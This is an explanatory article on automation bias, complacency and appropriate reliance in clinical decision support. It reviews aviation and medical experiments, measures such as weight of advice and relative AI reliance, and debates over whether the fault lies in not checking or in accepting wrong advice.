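# Automation bias and appropriate reliance in clinical decision support

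## What automation bias and appropriate reliance mean

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician alerts, classifications or recommendations about a particular patient. Clinicians who use it must decide many times a day whether to follow its advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when, and only when, one should. Automation bias, the tendency to use automated advice instead of carefully seeking and weighing information, is the best-known way of failing to do this. Researchers mostly accept these loose definitions, but they disagree about what "should" means, and so about which clinicians are making a mistake.

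The software takes several forms. A prescribing system compares a new order with the patient's record and interrupts the doctor with an alert if, for instance, two drugs interact dangerously. Many electrocardiographs print a suggested diagnosis next to the heart tracing. Image classifiers take a scan or a tissue slide and return a label or a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 28 pathology experts a tool that estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a patch of tissue. Large language models take a written description of the patient and return a diagnosis or a treatment plan in ordinary prose. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease medicine, discusses them as a source of specialist consultations. Their advice is harder to check than an alert because a paragraph can be partly right, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point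 out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and because a model presents false information it has made up in the same fluent, confident language as facts.

In all these arrangements, the clinician makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Rosbach and colleagues give two reasons why hospitals do not let the software decide by itself: medical mistakes hurt people, and it is legally unsettled who is liable for mistakes the software makes. The arrangement works only if the clinician catches at least some of the software's errors. Research on automation bias grew out of an experiment in which several airline pilots shut down the wrong engine.

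### The engine-fire study

In 1990 researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested twelve two-person crews, all from one American airline, in simulated flights. Four crews read their procedures from a paper checklist. Four had an electronic list on a touch screen, where the pilot touched each item and the system verified it. The remaining four had a more automated list, which sensed about 70 per cent of the items, showed the completed ones in green and left the rest to the crew.

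The final flight included a simulated bird strike just after take-off. An engine-fire warning lit up for nine seconds. Both engines lost performance, but the right one was much worse affected, with very little thrust and very low instrument readings. A crew that studied those readings could work out which engine was worse affected.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared what the crews did next. One of the four crews with the paper checklist shut down the left engine, the healthier of the two. Two of the four crews with the touch-each-item list made the same error, as did three of the four with the automated list, though one of those three restarted the engine at once. Writers often quote the result for the automated and paper checklists as 75 per cent of pilots against 25 per cent, but these percentages represent three crews and one crew. The crews also discussed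 fewer pieces of information about the aircraft as the checklist became more automated. Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist that encourages pilots to read the aircraft's state from the list rather than from the instruments "will discourage information gathering".

This is very weak evidence of how large the effect is. If the checklists made no difference and half of these eight crews were going to make the error anyway, a gap of three to one or wider, in one direction or the other, would still turn up nearly half the time. An expert observer in the cockpit rated the crews with the automated list highest for communication and decision-making, and all twelve crews landed safely. The study contributed a suspicion about mechanism, which is that people who have a convenient summary of the evidence may stop looking at the evidence itself.

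### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

Kathleen Mosier developed the idea further with another psychologist, Linda Skitka, and in 1996 they named it automation bias. They defined it as the tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cue is whatever the system shows its user. The definition describes how a person reaches a decision, so the bias can occur even when the system's advice is correct. Researchers usually look for it in errors, where it is easier to detect.

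Researchers look for two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with 120 medical students, applies both terms to medicine. Students made omission errors when they overlooked a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared, and commission errors when they obeyed a false alert. Commission errors can quickly affect patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some of the patients then received unnecessary drugs.

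In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of commission error: following a machine's directive without verifying it against other information, and following it despite contrary indications from other sources. These can be called weak and strong automation bias. Medical authors have tended to use one or the other. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, describes the weak form, in which the clinician accepts the system's guidance and stops searching for confirmation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a commission error in the strong sense, as following incorrect advice while possessing clinical information that contradicts it. A doctor who follows the system without opening the chart fits only the 2019 description, because she has no contrary information. Two papers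 can therefore both report "automation bias" while counting different things.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias differently. Their experts judged the same tissue images twice, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with the tool's estimate on the screen. The researchers recorded automation bias whenever an expert gave up a correct first judgement for incorrect advice, which this literature calls a negative consultation. This measure does not require guessing how the experts reasoned, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a careless change of mind from a careful one.

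Automation complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system less than one should. It usually occurs when a person has several tasks at once, one of which is to watch a machine that rarely fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not eliminate it. The review argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the danger for clinicians is greatest when the system is generally reliable, they have several concurrent tasks and they are at the end of a shift.

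### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance, which is a reason to be careful about attributing automation bias to too much trust. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, acting on what the system displays. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all affect whether that intention becomes action. A doctor can therefore trust a tool but not use it because opening it takes too long, or rely on a tool she does not trust.

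Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's performance warrants, and distrust is less. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A radiologist might reasonably trust a tool on large solid nodules but not on faint ones, whereas a single level of trust for the whole product would be too high for the faint nodules or too low for the large solid ones.

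An experiment in Skitka's report shows how much attitude and behaviour can differ. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer, tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

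Afterwards the participants estimated that the aid's directives had been right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. By Lee and See's definition, they were on average slightly distrustful of the aid, yet they still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect. Overtrust therefore cannot fully explain why they followed it.

### Misuse, disuse and algorithm aversion

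People also err by ignoring machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation misuse, and its neglect or underuse disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a job without regard to the effects on the people still working in it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. An example of disuse is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

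Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. If one order in a thousand is dangerous, and a prescribing system catches every dangerous order but also flags 5 per cent of the safe ones, a doctor will see about fifty false alerts for each true one. She will understandably get used to dismissing them, and will eventually dismiss a true one.

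Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related reluctance that has less to do with nuisance, in which people ignore accurate recommendations, or avoid a system altogether, because they overrate their own ability or remember the system's past errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. It matters for automation bias because the obvious advice, to be more sceptical of the machine, is bad for clinicians who are already too sceptical.

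The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" have meaning only relative to a standard. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and also report a common definition, which is adopting a wrong output or delegating when one ought not to. A case can meet the second definition without meeting the first. Even a very good tool is sometimes wrong, and a person who follows it in those cases adopts a wrong output without necessarily relying on the tool more than its record warrants.

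### The puzzle, and four radiologists

Psychologists measure how far a person moves towards advice using the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means that they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells at 40 per cent, sees the tool's figure of 60 and settles on 55, her weight of advice is 0.75. The weight is the same whether the true share is 60 per cent, in which case she improved her estimate, or 40 per cent, in which case she abandoned a correct one.

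Skitka's students show the same pattern over 100 events. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the group that had it gave about eleven more correct responses than the group without it. On the twelve where it was silent or wrong, they gave about six fewer. Overall, the group with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the group without it. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists did better overall with the tool, even though its advice led some of them to abandon correct answers, at a rate of about 7 per cent. Giving up one's own view for a machine's can be an error or good practice, and an observer can't tell which from the act alone.

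Four imagined cases help show where the difference might lie. In each, a radiologist is reading a chest scan that contains a lung nodule, a small rounded spot that may or may not be cancer, and her hospital's software wrongly labels it benign. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this can happen. A usually reliable system is given an image unlike those in its training data but still confidently predicts low risk, and a busy clinician does not question the prediction.

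In the unread case she signs the report without opening the images. She has no view of her own about the nodule.

In the doubtful case, she studies the images and leans towards "suspicious" with low confidence. She knows that the tool is right more often than she is on nodules of this kind, so she follows its advice.

In the confident case, the nodule has clear warning signs, such as a spiky margin and growth since the last scan. She sees them, knows what they mean and is sure of her judgment, but follows the tool anyway.

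In the pressured case, she thinks the tool is wrong but accepts its label because the hospital requires a written justification for every override and she still has many scans to read.

All four patients go home with the same false reassurance, and the hospital's records would show four agreements between doctor and software. A count of negative consultations would include the last three cases but not the unread one, because there the doctor had no first judgement to give up.

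One view is that a clinician shows automation bias whenever she uses the output instead of examining the evidence. A second is that she over-relies when she accepts wrong advice. A third is that she is at fault only when she departs from what a rational user with the same information would do. A fourth is that the serious failing is to follow a machine against evidence she has seen and understood. A fifth defends epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own because of whose judgement it is. On this view, deferring to a better judge can be right even when that judge is wrong.

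## The view that the fault lies in not checking

On this view, reliance should be judged by how the clinician reached her decision, and she over-relied if she accepted the software's advice without checking it. The best argument for this is that when she decides, she doesn't know whether the advice is correct, but she can choose whether to check. A radiologist who signs a report without opening the images has done the same thing whether the software's label turns out to be right or wrong. The 1996 definition of automation bias, as a shortcut that replaces search, fits this argument.

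Another argument for checking is the practical one that a second reader can catch what the first misses. Suppose that software misses 10 per cent of cancers, that a radiologist reading alone misses 20 per cent, and that their misses are unrelated. If either can raise the alarm, only 2 per cent of cancers get past both. If the radiologist copies the software, 10 per cent get past, the same as with the software alone. These figures are invented, and real misses overlap more, since a nodule that is hard for software to detect is often hard for a person too. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly recommends that clinicians try to find errors themselves and use the software as an independent check.

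Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision substitution" for cases where clinicians adopt a recommendation with little or no assessment of their own. Clinicians may do this when they are under pressure to be productive, even though vendors sell the product as "decision support".

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes mental effort, which people tend to avoid. Janhonen and colleagues point out that a shortcut that usually gives the right answer has generally been worth taking. A clinician may not notice that she has taken it. Janhonen and colleagues also describe a 2023 trial in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with the AI's misleading effect, yet the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. Asking people whether they checked is therefore a poor way to find out.

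People can also feel that a machine shares the responsibility. They tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Perhaps people treat an automated aid as another member of the group.

Her flight-simulation experiment with 80 students, which she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, gives this idea some support. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the instruments made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The students answered this question after the flights, though, so some who had followed the aid into mistakes may have been excusing themselves. (The same three researchers later tested whether holding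 people accountable makes them check.)

In that experiment, students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce and followed about 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations. They could have avoided these errors by looking at a gauge or a map on the same screen. Skitka found that every student in the aided group remembered afterwards that these instruments were accurate, so ignorance does not explain the errors. General inattention does not explain the missed events either, because students without an aid caught nearly all of them.

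Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review offers an explanation based on attention that does not assume anyone is lazy. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention between them. When a machine takes over one task and keeps doing it well, she learns nothing new by checking it, so she looks more at the tasks she still has to do herself. The machine rarely fails, so usually nothing bad happens and the habit grows stronger. If she notices a failure, she watches the machine more closely for a while.

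This explanation covers both complacency and automation bias, and it can account for people who look at the evidence without taking it in. Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness", which would explain why experts show it as well as novices.

The classic evidence for the attention account is an experiment that Parasuraman published in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants in a simulated flight tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system dealt with engine faults. Sometimes the system failed to respond to a fault, and the participants had to notice this and step in. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants detected 33 per cent of the failures when reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. When monitoring was the only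 task, people with a constant system monitored it well. This suggests that the participants who missed failures were able to see them but had their attention elsewhere.

### The prescribing experiments

The flight experiments don't show whether people trained in medicine would behave the same way on a medical task. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested this with 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients from lists of three or eight drugs. Every list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the error of prescribing it as potentially lethal for one patient and serious for five.

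The alert software was off for three patients and worked correctly for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the dangerous drug and a false alert about a safe one. The students could open a standard Australian drug reference at any time, which contained what they needed to identify the error. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should "always double check" with the reference.

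Students made far fewer prescribing errors when the software was correct than when it was off, and far more when it was wrong. They prescribed the dangerous drug in 49.1 per cent of cases with the software off, 8.3 per cent when it was correct and 77.8 per cent when it was wrong. They left out the safe drug in 64.3 per cent of cases where the software falsely warned them about it, compared with 7.4 per cent with the software off.

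Most experiments on automation bias measure only errors, from which researchers infer that people did not check. This experiment also logged every drug entry that the students opened. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analyses the log, excluding cases in which the experimenters had interrupted the students, which leaves 240 cases for each version of the software. The paper's percentages convert into the following numbers of cases.

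| What happened with the dangerous drug | Software off | Software correct | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student opened its entry and caught the error | 73 | 98 | 20 |
| Student caught the error without opening its entry | 54 | 122 | 35 |
| Student opened its entry but missed the error | 40 | 8 | 17 |
| Student missed the error without opening its entry | 73 | 12 | 168 |

Students opened the reference entry for the dangerous drug in 113 cases with the software off, but in only 37 when the software wrongly gave no warning. The number of errors they caught fell from 127 to 55. Catches by students who had opened the entry fell by 53, so most of the decline accompanied a failure to look things up. Catches made without opening the entry, presumably from what students already knew, fell by 19. The missing warning seems to have made students less likely to search their own memories as well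 as the reference.

False alerts produced a similar pattern. Students who did not open the entry for the wrongly flagged drug obeyed the alert 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.9 per cent for those who did. But students overall opened this entry in nearly half of the cases, far more often than they opened the entry for the dangerous drug that the software had missed. This is probably because an alert names a particular drug and, in this system, came with a link to its entry, whereas a user who gets no alert has no particular drug to check.

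The experiment also supports the idea that people are saving effort. Students who missed dangerous drugs experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them, although Lyell and colleagues found no such difference for false alerts. When students used the reference, they spent about 34 per cent of their time in it when the software was off, 27 per cent when it was wrong and 18 per cent when it was correct.

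The evidence that the software reduced checking is stronger than the evidence that reduced checking caused the errors. Lyell and colleagues controlled which version of the software each student had for each patient, so the software did reduce checking. But the students chose whether to open an entry, and those who opened it may already have been suspicious or more careful in general. The researchers think it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors, which is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The participants were also students, with no time limit and no other patients waiting.

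Neither the interruptions nor the longer lists of drugs increased automation bias, which counts against the view that people stop checking because other tasks take up their attention. But the students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs even with short lists and no software, so perhaps the short lists were already demanding.

### Advice that is hard to verify

Specialists had mostly thought that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experiments and found it in single tasks too. These typically involved diagnosis, and the advice was difficult to verify. That difficulty partly reconciles the finding with the attention account, since one decision that is hard to check might use up as much attention as several easy ones.

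The students in Skitka's study could check the aid's advice by glancing at a gauge. A doctor checking a drug alert must read an entry and compare it with the patient's history. A radiologist needs years of training and some minutes of study to check a label on a scan. Nobody can retrace how some tools reach their answers. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if no person could assess all the factors behind a recommendation within a clinically reasonable time, the result is decision substitution, whatever the vendor calls the product.

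This seems too strict, because a clinician can often check a conclusion without retracing the reasoning. In one of their own examples, an algorithm recommends that a patient go home and have physical therapy there. The patient cannot walk even on level ground and has stairs at the building's entrance and up to the bedroom, but the algorithm has no information about the building. A clinician can catch this error by asking the patient about the stairs, without understanding the algorithm. Similarly, a radiologist can check an image classifier's conclusion by looking at the nodule herself, even though she can't inspect the classifier's workings.

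The absence of an alert is harder to check. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on pharmacy software, describes systems that prioritize orders for pharmacists to review and suppress alerts rated as low risk. A pharmacist may take the lack of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. To verify that, she would have to examine every order, and the software would save her no time.

Lyell and colleagues accept that verifying every prescription is "impractical and undesirable". They advise clinicians to check when they suspect a safety problem, or when the drug or the condition is unfamiliar. This is sensible, but if it is acceptable to leave some prescriptions unchecked, a doctor who did not check has not necessarily done anything wrong.

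### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so even an ideal operator, who looked at each one exactly as often as was worthwhile, would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appeared. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of monitoring and show that the person fell below it. Moray called the opposite failing, looking more often than is optimal, scepticism.

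A simple calculation shows how this works for a single piece of advice. Let *p* be the chance that the tool is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the harm that an uncaught error does, and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units as the harm. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check catches 80 per cent of errors, an uncaught error does 500 units of harm, and the burden of making a check is equivalent to 5 units of harm. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 units of harm on average, which outweighs the burden. If the tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a check prevents only 4 units and isn't worth making. The two are equal at an error rate of 1.25 per cent, or one case in 80. A doctor who never checks could therefore go from careless to reasonable because the vendor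 released a better version of the tool.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error would do and how likely it is. If an uncaught error would do 5,000 units of harm, checking is well worth it even at an error rate of 1 per cent, since it prevents 40 units on average for a burden of 5. Errors are more likely than average when a scan looks unlike the software's training images, or when the doctor rarely prescribes the drug in question. This is a good reason to advise doctors to check unfamiliar cases.

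The result is more troubling for tools that are hard to verify. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time but a check would catch only 20 per cent of its errors, the check prevents 2 units of harm but still has a downside of 5. Clinicians therefore have the best excuse for not checking the tools that most worry Janhonen and colleagues. The calculation gives no reason to think such tools are safe, and a hospital might reasonably decide not to buy one.

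The calculation leaves out a benefit of checking: users learn how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a new scanner raises the tool's error rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. A doctor who stopped checking when the rate was 1 per cent has no way of noticing the change. She could detect it by checking a random sample of cases, which would take much less effort than checking them all.

Moray and Inagaki's objection weakens the experimental evidence, though not equally for every study. Skitka's students had little excuse for ignoring the gauges, because a glance takes so little effort. Each glance may have taken their eyes off the target they were tracking with the joystick, but students with the aid did not track it significantly better than students without it, so there is no sign that they used the attention they saved to track better.

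The medical students are harder to fault. Their patients were fictional, so a missed error harmed nobody, and each student received two cinema vouchers for taking part. A student weighing the harm of an error against the effort of looking things up had little reason to check. The researchers had asked them to act as if they were treating real patients and always to double check, so they did disregard an instruction, but this does not show that they checked less than a doctor on a ward should.

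A few researchers have tried to measure monitoring against an optimum, as Moray and Inagaki proposed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model that assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, so a more reliable machine does not always justify less monitoring. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people who had constant, highly reliable automation. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, because it compares what people did with what they should have done.

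### Is complacency only a "folk model"?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more radically in 2004 that complacency explains nothing. They called it a "folk model", a familiar label that people mistake for an explanation. Suppose investigators conclude that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent. If their only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, they have just described the accident again. No evidence could prove such an explanation wrong, and it would fit almost any accident.

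Parasuraman, with Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, replied in 2008 that researchers define such concepts precisely, measure them separately from the errors they are supposed to explain, and use them to make predictions that experiments can refute.

Dekker and Hollnagel are right about any accident report that infers complacency from the accident alone. The prescribing experiments do not have this problem, because the log recorded which entries each student opened separately from the errors the student made. It could have shown that opening an entry made no difference. When the software was correct, opening an entry made almost no difference, as students caught 92.5 per cent of the errors if they opened it and 91 per cent if they did not. The prediction that longer lists would increase automation bias turned out to be wrong, so the idea can be tested. People do check less when they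 have software, and researchers can measure this, but the log does not show how much they ought to check.

### The four radiologists

On this view, the radiologist in the unread case shows automation bias, and would have shown it even if the nodule had been harmless. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* associates weak automation bias of this kind with negligence. Under Moray and Inagaki's objection, signing without looking could be reasonable if the tool were accurate enough. It would have to be very accurate, because a missed cancer does great harm and looking at the images takes minutes.

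The radiologist in the doubtful case has done nothing wrong. She studied the images, formed a view and weighed it against what she knew about the tool.

The confident case is awkward for this view. The radiologist looked at the scan and understood the warning signs, so she passes a test of whether she checked. A defender could reply that the 1996 definition includes processing information as well as seeking it, and that she failed to give the signs their proper weight. But to say what weight was proper, the defender needs a standard for what to conclude after checking, which the rule that one should check does not provide.

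The radiologist in the pressured case also passes this test, because she examined the nodule and concluded for herself that the tool was wrong. She may be at fault for signing a report she did not believe, but this is not automation bias, and looking at the scan again would not have helped. The hospital made it easy for her to check the software but discouraged her from acting on what she found.

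## The view that over-reliance means accepting wrong advice

In the pressured case, the radiologist examined the scan, but her patient still went home with false reassurance. Many researchers judge reliance by such results. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

This definition is practical because a researcher needs to know only the advice, the clinician's decision and the right answer, and doesn't have to guess whether the clinician was lazy, rushed or impressed. Researchers can also, in principle, compare results across specialties, since heart tracings and tissue slides both have right answers. The definition also reflects what matters to patients. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer alone but misses it because of incorrect advice.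 The missed diagnosis harms the patient even if the physician thought carefully first.

### Answer, advice, answer

A simple count of accepted errors includes some that the software did not cause. If a doctor and a tool both classify a cancerous nodule as benign, the doctor has accepted wrong advice, but she would have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer and colleagues think there is an ethical difference between this doctor and one who gave up a correct answer because of the advice. To tell the two cases apart, they use a design from research on how people take advice from each other, in which the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again.

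They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. If the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of the two is right, and there are four possible outcomes. The last column of the table gives an invented example in which a reader and a tool disagree on 1,000 scans. The tool is right on 700 and the reader on 300. The reader follows the tool in 800 cases, and the tool is right in 640 of those.

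| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 640 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 140 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance, or over-reliance | 160 |

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the outcomes in two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the advice was right and their first answer was wrong. For this reader it is 640 / 700, or 91 per cent. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where that answer was right and the advice was wrong. For her it is 140 / 300, or 47 per cent. The other 160 cases are over-reliance errors, though whether she did anything wrong in them depends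 on what she could have known at the time.

Either ratio is misleading without the other. If the reader had ignored the tool completely, she would have made no over-reliance errors and her relative self-reliance would have been perfect, but she would have been wrong about 700 scans. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that tests of how well people work with AI measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

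Together, the two ratios also show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. If the reader had followed the tool in 800 cases picked at random, she would on average have followed it in 80 per cent of the cases where it was right and resisted it in 20 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Her actual figures, 91 and 47 per cent, are both higher, so she had some ability to spot its mistakes.

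Explanations of a tool's advice often change how much of it people accept without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An overall score can rise just because people accept more advice and most of it is right.

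### Pathologists and the 25 per cent threshold

Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this design with practising experts. Of their 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and just over half of all participants had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant judged 20 images, giving 560 assisted estimates. The tool was a working image-analysis model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

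The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true share of tumour cells. A sample needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist puts a sample above the threshold when it is really below, the genetic test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The experts adopted advice that contradicted their first judgement in only 67 of the 560 estimates. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in 38 they gave up a correct judgement. The 38 harmful changes account for the 7 per cent rate of automation bias, which is within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues reported for other medical specialties. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases where the expert was right and the tool was wrong, because the 560 estimates also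 include those where the tool was right or agreed with the expert.

The experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They made 19 harmful changes in each condition, but in those cases their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, the gap could be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance. They did find that the experts moved significantly further towards the tool's estimates under the countdown. The average weight of advice, in a version that always lies between 0 and 1, was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

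Although harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. With the tool, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. The two results differ because the count of harmful and helpful changes depends on a threshold, while the average error depends on distance from the truth. If the true share is 30 per cent and a pathologist moves from 26 to 24, the change counts as harmful because it crosses the threshold, though her estimate has hardly changed. A move from 60 to 30 when the true share is 60 does not count as harmful, because both estimates are above the threshold. The threshold has a good clinical justification, but a researcher who judges reliance by outcomes still has to choose which outcomes to measure.

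The experiment also lacked a group that judged the images twice without the tool. Estimating tumour cells by eye is imprecise, so the experts might have made some of the 67 changes anyway.

### When doctors ignore good advice

In their 2026 paper *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. The participants read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and several kinds of endoscopy, and gave an answer before and after seeing an AI's advice. In most experiments, the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time.

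The paper codes each case with three digits, for the first answer, the advice and the final answer, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. A doctor who gives up a correct answer for wrong advice produces the pattern 100, and one who keeps her correct answer produces 101. Cabitza and colleagues measure automation bias as

log { [*N*100 / (*N* − *N*100)] / [*N*101 / (*N* − *N*101)] },

where *N*100 and *N*101 are the numbers of cases with each pattern and *N* is the number of all cases. The measure is zero if doctors give up correct answers as often as they keep them, and negative if they keep them more often. A matching measure, self-anchoring bias, compares cases where doctors stick to a wrong answer despite correct advice (010) with cases where they switch (011).

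The pooled figure for automation bias was −1.5 in the paper's table and −1.83 in its text. Zero on this scale would mean that doctors abandoned half of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, so these figures mean that they abandoned very roughly one in six. Cabitza and colleagues call this negligible, which is generous, because a hospital might care about losing that many correct answers.

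Still, the doctors were much worse at accepting good advice. The pooled figure for self-anchoring bias, again different in the table and the text, was 0.7 or 0.56, which means doctors who were wrong kept their answer nearly twice as often as they switched to the correct advice. The experiment with spinal X-rays was the exception. Overall, doctors switched to the AI's answer in 28 per cent of the cases where it differed from theirs.

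Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It is the share of all cases in which the doctor switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, kept a correct answer against wrong advice, or reached the right answer after she and the AI had both been wrong. The score also includes cases where both were right throughout and her confidence rose, and cases where both were wrong throughout and her confidence fell. The pooled score was 28 per cent, which they classify as poor.

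Reliance was not necessarily inappropriate in the other 72 per cent. A doctor who is right, sees correct advice and stays equally confident adds nothing to the score, and one who was already fully confident cannot become more so. The AI contradicted the first answer in only 27 per cent of cases, so in most cases the score depended largely on changes in confidence. The doctors' accuracy improved slightly with the AI, even in two experiments where the AI was less accurate than the average participant.

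### Do researchers count the same thing?

Researchers do not yet have the shared definition they need to compare studies. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of classifying the same behaviour. Ten studies used only the advice and the final answer. Another ten also used the first answer, following Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used an approach that Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, which classifies the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or detrimental.

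If a person is wrong both before and after receiving wrong advice, the case counts as over-reliance under the first approach but is excluded under the second. If good advice leads a person to correct a mistake, Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance, whereas Raees and Papangelis list it under the third approach as "beneficial over-reliance". The term "over-reliance" can therefore refer to a corrected diagnosis as well as a missed cancer.

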